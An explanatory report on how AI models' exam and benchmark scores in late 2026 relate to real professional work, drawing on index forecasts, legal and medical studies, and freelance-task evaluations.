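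Progress may have accelerated further in the autumn of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162 in June, which still stood on 1 September. Then GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. Adding these two scores to Epoch AI's list of records raises the slope from 14 to about 16 points a year, if no other model set a record in between.

The rate from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 alone is about 27 points a year, but this is the same kind of two-model comparison that gave 46 points a year in 2023. Claude Fable 5's score has a 90% interval from 159 to 166, and varying it within that range gives rates from 20 to 35 points a year. Bogaart and colleagues call the new record notable but "just one data point". GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, so the high score isn't unique to one company's model.

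### Forecasts and results

Another way to judge whether progress is surprisingly fast is to compare it with forecasts that people made beforehand:

| Forecast | When | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' yearly rate, starting from GPT-5 | Late 2025 | About 166 by November 2026 | 174 |
| Manifold, highest index score of 2026 | April 2026 | 170 to 175 the likeliest range | 174 so far |
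| Epoch AI's trend, for GPT-6 Astra's release date | Data from 1 September 2026 | 165 (162 to 171) | 169 |
| Epoch AI's trend, for mid-November | Data from 1 September 2026 | 168 (164 to 174) | 174 |

The figure for Ho and colleagues is converted from their estimate of a rise of 0.55 units a year on an older version of the scale, which is about 13 index points a year. The upper end of their range for the yearly rate leads to about 170, so the result was higher than they would have expected.

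Epoch AI's trend did better, but its forecasts also reached only a few months ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 landed almost exactly on the upper limit of the 90% interval. If the trend had continued, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of a record at least that high.

On the prediction market Manifold, people bet play money on the question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* In April, the prices implied a 73% chance that the record would reach 170 or more by the end of the year, up from 62% in March. Epoch AI's straight-line trend reaches just under 170 on 31 December, so the bettors were expecting faster progress than that. They have been right so far, but one good result is not enough to show that they forecast better than the trend line.

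*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made detailed predictions about that year and overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged their own group's work and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. That figure gives each category of prediction equal weight, while giving each individual prediction equal weight produced 75% in February 2026. By July, preliminary data had raised their estimate to about 75%. Progress was faster than the index's past trend implied but slower than *AI 2027* had predicted, so whether AI has "beaten the forecasts" or "fallen short" depends on which forecasts are meant.

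### The November 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project

The same group has now brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

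This forecast is based on estimates of the speed of AI progress, not on exam scores. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. The AI Futures Project calculates from this that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. If AI is speeding up the work that produces better AI, future progress will be faster than past trends suggest, which would justify a large revision.

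This is more direct evidence about the pace of research than any exam score, but it is limited. It concerns one company, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which is itself a guess, its contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2-fold, which would mean little had changed, to 2.5-fold. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They say their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

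In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an earlier milestone, the full automation of coding at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported hardly any further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They considered METR's time horizons a weak basis for forecasting, because nobody knows what length of task would correspond to that milestone, and preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers. Three months later, a new estimate of one company's speed moved the forecast again. The group's forecasts deserve attention because they respond to evidence, but for the same reason the next update could move just as far in the other direction.

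Claude Fable 5.2's score is consistent with a doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress, since 27 points a year is about twice the trend of 14, but it is equally consistent with a lucky release after a slow summer. The next few records should help distinguish between the two. If the faster rate holds, the best score will be around 188 by May 2027, compared with about 181 on the earlier trend.

### Right once and right every time

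Exam scores and the index both measure average performance, which doesn't show how reliable a model is. Suppose one model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try, and its mistakes are random and equally likely on every question. It will answer a question correctly five times in a row about 86% of the time (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86). Another model might always fail the same 3% of questions and always get the rest right. It would also average 97%, but it would still answer 97% of the questions correctly five times in a row. Ku's repeated LSAT runs showed both kinds of mistake.

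Reliability can also improve faster than the average suggests. If the first model's accuracy on a single try rises from 97% to 99%, its average rises by only two points, but the share of questions it gets right five times in a row rises by nine, from 86% to 95%. To measure how fast reliability is improving, testers would have to ask several generations of models the same questions repeatedly and count a question as correct only if the model gets it right every time.

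## Comparing exam scores with professional work

A model that answered every LSAT question correctly on every attempt would show only that it can answer LSAT questions. People who quote such scores usually want to know something else, such as whether the model could do a junior lawyer's work. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people assume it measures. It is a property of a particular interpretation of a score, not of the exam itself. For example, a high bar exam score may be good evidence that someone knows contract law but poor evidence that they would serve a client well. When the test-takers are human, researchers can check an interpretation by tracking how the candidates do later.

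### What the exams predict about people

LSAC compares LSAT scores with first-year law school grades every year. In its *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026), the correlation averages 0.42 across 154 schools, so LSAT scores account for about 18% of the variation in first-year grades. Undergraduate grades have a correlation of only 0.24 with first-year grades, and combining them with LSAT scores raises the correlation to 0.50.

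These figures understate how useful the LSAT is for choosing among applicants. Schools admit students partly on their LSAT scores, so students at the same school tend to have similar scores, and the differences in their grades come mostly from other things. After correcting for this, LSAC estimates a correlation of 0.60 between applicants' LSAT scores and first-year grades, which still leaves nearly two thirds of the variation in grades unexplained. First-year grades also depend heavily on exams, so the 0.60 partly measures how well one exam predicts others.

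The bar exam is supposed to identify people who are fit to practise law, but until recently hardly anyone had compared its scores with lawyers' actual work. *Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024) matched the first bar exam scores of recently admitted Nevada lawyers with ratings from supervisors, peers and judges on 26 professional skills. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with ratings about 4% higher from judges, 2% higher from supervisors and no higher from peers. Bar scores explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, and the practical writing tasks, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's job, explained at most 3%.

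Scott and colleagues conclude that these effects are too small to matter in practice, but that may go slightly too far. They express each effect as a share of a five-point scale, but 99% of the lawyers who rated themselves averaged between 3 and 5, so a small share of the scale can be a noticeable share of the real differences between lawyers. Explaining 12% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, not far below the LSAT's uncorrected 0.42. The lawyers also suggested their own raters, and the study left out everyone who never passed, both of which could have made the relationship look weaker than it is.

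Other evidence is mixed. *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills* (Klein, 1983) compared the bar exam results of 485 applicants with their results on a two-day test of basic legal tasks, and found that the two measured similar but not identical skills. Scott and colleagues review research which found that Tennessee lawyers who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. But when 16 highly regarded attorneys took a simulated multiple-choice section, none would have passed, and those with the longest careers got fewer questions right. They had nothing at stake, but the result suggests that a good lawyer can do without much of what the exam tests.

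Two people who helped write the Nevada study, including the chair of the board that runs the state's exam, wrote in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023) that relying on the exam as the only measure of competence had been a mistake.

GPT-4 scored about 2.5 standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5 on the scale of first-time candidates. If the Nevada relationship of 4% per standard deviation also held for language models, judges would rate GPT-4's work about 10% higher, or half a point on the five-point scale. This estimate extends a straight line too far outside the data to be reliable, but it would imply only a modest improvement in working ability, even if a model's score meant the same as a person's.

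### Why a model's score may mean less

A person who passes the bar exam has usually acquired many other abilities, such as noticing that a document is missing or asking a client a follow-up question. The exam doesn't need to test these because most candidates have them. A model may have learned the law without learning these things, so the same score can come with very different abilities. The difference can also favour the model, which can read a large file of contracts much faster than any lawyer.

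Narayanan and Kapoor argued on AI Snake Oil in 2023 that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, which language models are good at, and too little on practical skills, which are harder to test. Even without contamination, a model has read so many similar questions that it can answer with shallower reasoning than a person would need. It has much less to draw on for a legal question about a new technology or a judgment from last week. Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed with the linguist Emily Bender that exams designed for people lack construct validity for bots.

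Narayanan and Kapoor cited ChatGPT's failure on a business school question as an example of shallow reasoning. The researcher Melanie Mitchell had fooled it by changing details of the question in ways that wouldn't trouble a person. But a reader who tried the same prompt on GPT-4 reported in the comments that it answered correctly every time. Later models' results on newly written exams further weaken the claim that chatbots reason shallowly. The other part of the argument, that an exam leaves out much of the job, doesn't depend on how a model reasons.

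*Silicon Formalism* (2026) asked language models to decide, as judges, which of two states' laws applied to a car accident. Professional judges given the same problem had paid little attention to the legal rule. The models tended to follow it, and resembled law students more than judges. This isn't necessarily a fault, since some people would prefer a judge who follows the rule. But a model that reasons like a good student will do better on exams than a comparison with experienced professionals would suggest.

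The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that gains on exams have often come before gains on practical tasks. More computing power and better training improve both, so a rising exam score can be a useful sign of practical progress even if the exam doesn't measure practical skill. Law is a good field for checking this because researchers have now tested models on both short questions and whole assignments.

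### Short legal questions

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 American professors who taught contract law from the same textbook. The professors supplied questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Some asked what a case or rule said, while others asked how the law would apply to new facts or whether a rule was good policy. Each professor answered ten questions written by other people, spending about three minutes on each and doing no research. Two Google products, the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which could consult the textbook, answered all 40 at a similar length.

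The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between two AI answers. When the choice was between an AI's answer and a colleague's, they preferred the AI's about 75% of the time. Every professor preferred the AI's answers more often than not. The professors could also flag answers as harmful to learning, and on average they flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the professors'.

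Longer answers won more often, but length, structure and other surface features explain only part of the preference for the AI answers. The professors' three-minute limit is a more serious restriction. It makes the test realistic for a conversation after class, but professors with more time and research materials might have written much better answers. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* quotes the study's leader, Julian Nyarko, as saying that the team isn't advocating wholesale adoption of AI tutors.

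The professors made their choices in August 2025, so to include newer models, Salinas and colleagues used another language model as the judge, after checking that it usually agreed with the professors' majority. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first but put Gemini 3.1 Pro below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models ranked above the professors on average, including the weakest, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

LegalBench, a collection of public legal reasoning tasks, is closer to an ordinary exam. In Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), updated on 1 October, Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.6%, and the top 27 models are within four percentage points of each other. GPT-5, which came out ten months before Claude Fable 5, scored 86.0%. Anyone who followed legal AI through LegalBench alone would think that progress had almost stopped.

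### Whole legal assignments

The Legal Agent Benchmark tests work much closer to a lawyer's job. Harvey, a company that makes software for lawyers, released it in May 2026 with more than 1,200 tasks from 24 areas of practice. In one task, a company is up for sale, and the model has to read its contracts and an internal memo, then write a report on the clauses that a change of owner would affect. Experts wrote over 75,000 grading criteria, or about 62 per task. A model passes a task only if it meets all the criteria for that task.

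*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 passed only 7.1% of a separate set of tasks and GPT-5.5 only 2.1%. On LegalBench, however, GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

By November, two outside companies had tested newer models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), with 27.1%. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a rule that a model gets no credit for a task if its work contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented or mistaken statement that would mislead a reader on an important point.

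| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | Not in the top 15 | |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |
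| Astra for Law 6.2 | Not listed | 20.8% | 0.03 |

The hallucination rule seems to change the order a lot. Muse Wonder Full, Qwen 4 Max and Grok 4.7 score about half as high with Artificial Analysis as with Vals AI, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely hallucinates, scores almost the same. The two companies also use different AI models as judges, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Because there are only 120 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon's score has a margin of error of about eight points.

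Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, is near the bottom of this table. LegalBench isn't a reliable guide to these results either. Vals AI has run Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.7 on both LegalBench and Harvey's tasks. Gemini 4 Argon is the best of the five on both, but the order of the other four on LegalBench is reversed on Harvey's tasks. Some of that reversal is probably chance, since the four have similar scores.

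A model can have a low pass rate even when most of its work is good. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria in Vals AI's test. If a task has 62 criteria and the misses are independent, a model at that level would pass about 10% of tasks (0.963^62 ≈ 0.10). It passed 27%, so its misses must have been concentrated in some of the tasks. A small improvement in the work could also raise the pass rate sharply. If the misses were independent, meeting 98.9% of the criteria instead of 96.3% would raise the pass rate from about 10% to about 50%.

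GPT-6.2 Astra came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra and passed about twice as many tasks in both companies' tests. In Artificial Analysis's test, it met 93.8% of the criteria, up from GPT-6 Astra's 90.6%. That is real progress in a short time, though the doubling makes it look larger than it is. Comparing Gemini 4 Argon's 27.1% with the 7.1% from May is less reliable, because between the two results Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks and Vals AI changed the software that runs the models.

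Harvey has a commercial interest in these results. It spent years passing customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and now has its own legal model, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Low scores for general models make specialised software look more necessary. The conclusion by Grupen and colleagues that no single model is best at everything does too, since Harvey can choose among models for its customers. The outside tests reduce this concern but don't remove it, because Harvey wrote the tasks.

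A bigger problem is that none of these reports gives a score for human lawyers. A junior lawyer might meet every criterion on 80% of the tasks or on 10%. Until someone measures this, readers can use the pass rates to compare models but not to decide whether a model does the work as well as a lawyer.

The missing human scores help explain how AI can win 75% of comparisons with professors and still fail nearly three quarters of Harvey's tasks. The professors only had to choose the better of two short answers, while Harvey's tasks require a model to meet a long list of requirements. The grading method also matters. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which practising attorneys judged answers that researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. The attorneys recovered the right order almost perfectly when they compared answers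 in pairs, but barely at all when they scored each answer against a list of criteria. Real answers, though, differ in which issues they cover, and lists of criteria are better suited to catching missed issues.

### When people use the chatbot

A model in the legal tests works alone, but in practice a person often has to describe the problem and decide what to do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of use in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

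Participants read descriptions of medical problems, named the conditions they suspected, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had already agreed on the right answers.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

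The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Bean and colleagues also found that neither standard medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The models had enough medical knowledge to help, but the people who needed it didn't get it from them. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

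People with medical training can get much more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students, half of them with a language model's help, diagnosed written cases. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, and the others 32.4%. On one case, 85.3% of the students with the model got it right and nobody without it did. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can often recognise a good suggestion, which may explain much of the difference from the British study. The tasks and models also differed, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much training matters.

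### Freelance projects and research

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, extends the comparison beyond law and medicine by using projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The score is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. When the index was introduced, the best AI agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

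These figures support the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, but they also show how long the delay can be. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, could already score 180 on the LSAT, yet five months later the best agent failed more than 97% of the freelance projects. Over the next 13 months, LSAT scores had no room to rise, while the Remote Labor Index rose by almost 39 points. The near-perfect LSAT scores came before the improvement in paid work, but nobody could have used them to predict its timing or size.

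Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. Hong reported in November 2026 that no model met that standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

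Claude Fable 5.2's results look very different from one test to another:

| Test | What the score counts | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Projects done at least as well as by a professional | 41.3% |
| Epoch AI's own work | Average grade, with partial credit | 82% |
| Epoch AI's own work | Tasks done to the standard of an employee | None |
| Harvey's tasks, run by Vals AI | Tasks with every criterion met | 5.0% |

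The tasks differ, and so do the standards for acceptable work. A freelance project can succeed if the result matches what one professional delivered, while Epoch AI compared the models with what it expects from its own specialists. Giving partial credit raises the average grade, and requiring work to meet every criterion lowers the pass rate. None of these percentages therefore measures the share of a job that AI can do.

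The Remote Labor Index is the most useful of them for judging how fast models are improving, because it has results from two dates, but like a pass mark, it can make a moderate improvement look like a leap. Epoch AI's test has results from only one date so far, but its average grades would rise as models improved, even before any model met the full standard. Running the same tasks on next year's models would make it a good measure of the speed of improvement.

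### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan distinguish between verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. Answering an LSAT question is verifiable because there is an answer key, and writing a program is verifiable when tests can check it. Advising a client or deciding what to investigate next is open-ended because doing it well depends on judgement. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task.

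Their position has changed since 2023, when Narayanan and Kapoor called it far-fetched that ChatGPT could replace professionals. All three now describe AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on how fast models improve.

Epoch AI's observations fit the distinction. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious handicap when a model has to improve its own drafts, a skill that multiple-choice exams hardly test. On Harvey's tasks, Grupen and colleagues found that models which checked a draft and then revised it had pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, a large difference when the best model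 passed 7.1% of tasks.

The length of the work may matter as much as whether anyone can check the answer. In the study of law professors, Gemini's win rate was 77% on questions about what a case or statute said and 74% on questions that applied the law to new facts. If open-endedness were the main obstacle, the gap should have been much wider. Models also fail most of Harvey's tasks, even though these come with detailed criteria that make them partly verifiable. A model can write a good 90-word answer to an open question and still make a mistake somewhere in a long report.

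It is harder to establish whether the gap is growing. Scores rose very quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which includes work that someone has to judge, while the LSAT can no longer show improvement on verifiable tasks. To measure the gap over time, researchers would need to run the same models on tests of both kinds, each with plenty of room for scores to rise.

### Before inferring job performance from an exam

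The first thing to look for is a test of real assignments from the job, including their files and vague instructions. Without one, a high exam score is good evidence of knowledge but weak evidence of anything else. GPT-4 did worse on the written half of the bar exam than on the multiple-choice half, an early sign that the multiple-choice score alone would mislead. A test of real assignments is far more informative if human professionals have done the same assignments under the same time limit.

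The right measure of success depends on who will check the work. If an experienced lawyer will review every draft, the share of criteria met is a fair guide to how much the model helps, though the time spent checking should be counted against it. If the draft will go straight to a client, the share of tasks with no serious mistake matters more. A model meant for the public needs a trial with members of the public, because neither the model's own score nor a trial with trained users shows how well the public will do with it.

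To judge how fast chatbots are improving at professional work, a reader needs results from the same work test at two dates, with an average grade as well as a pass rate. A rise in exam scores alone is a reason to expect some improvement at work, but it isn't enough to predict how much or how soon.

An employer can also run a small test. A law firm could take 20 finished assignments that have never been online, give a model the same files and instructions, and have partners choose between the two versions without knowing which is which. If the model's work were as good as the lawyers', it would win about ten times. With only 20 pairs, anything from six to fourteen wins could easily be chance, but a split as lopsided as the professors' 75% (15 of 20) would be barely enough to suggest a real difference.
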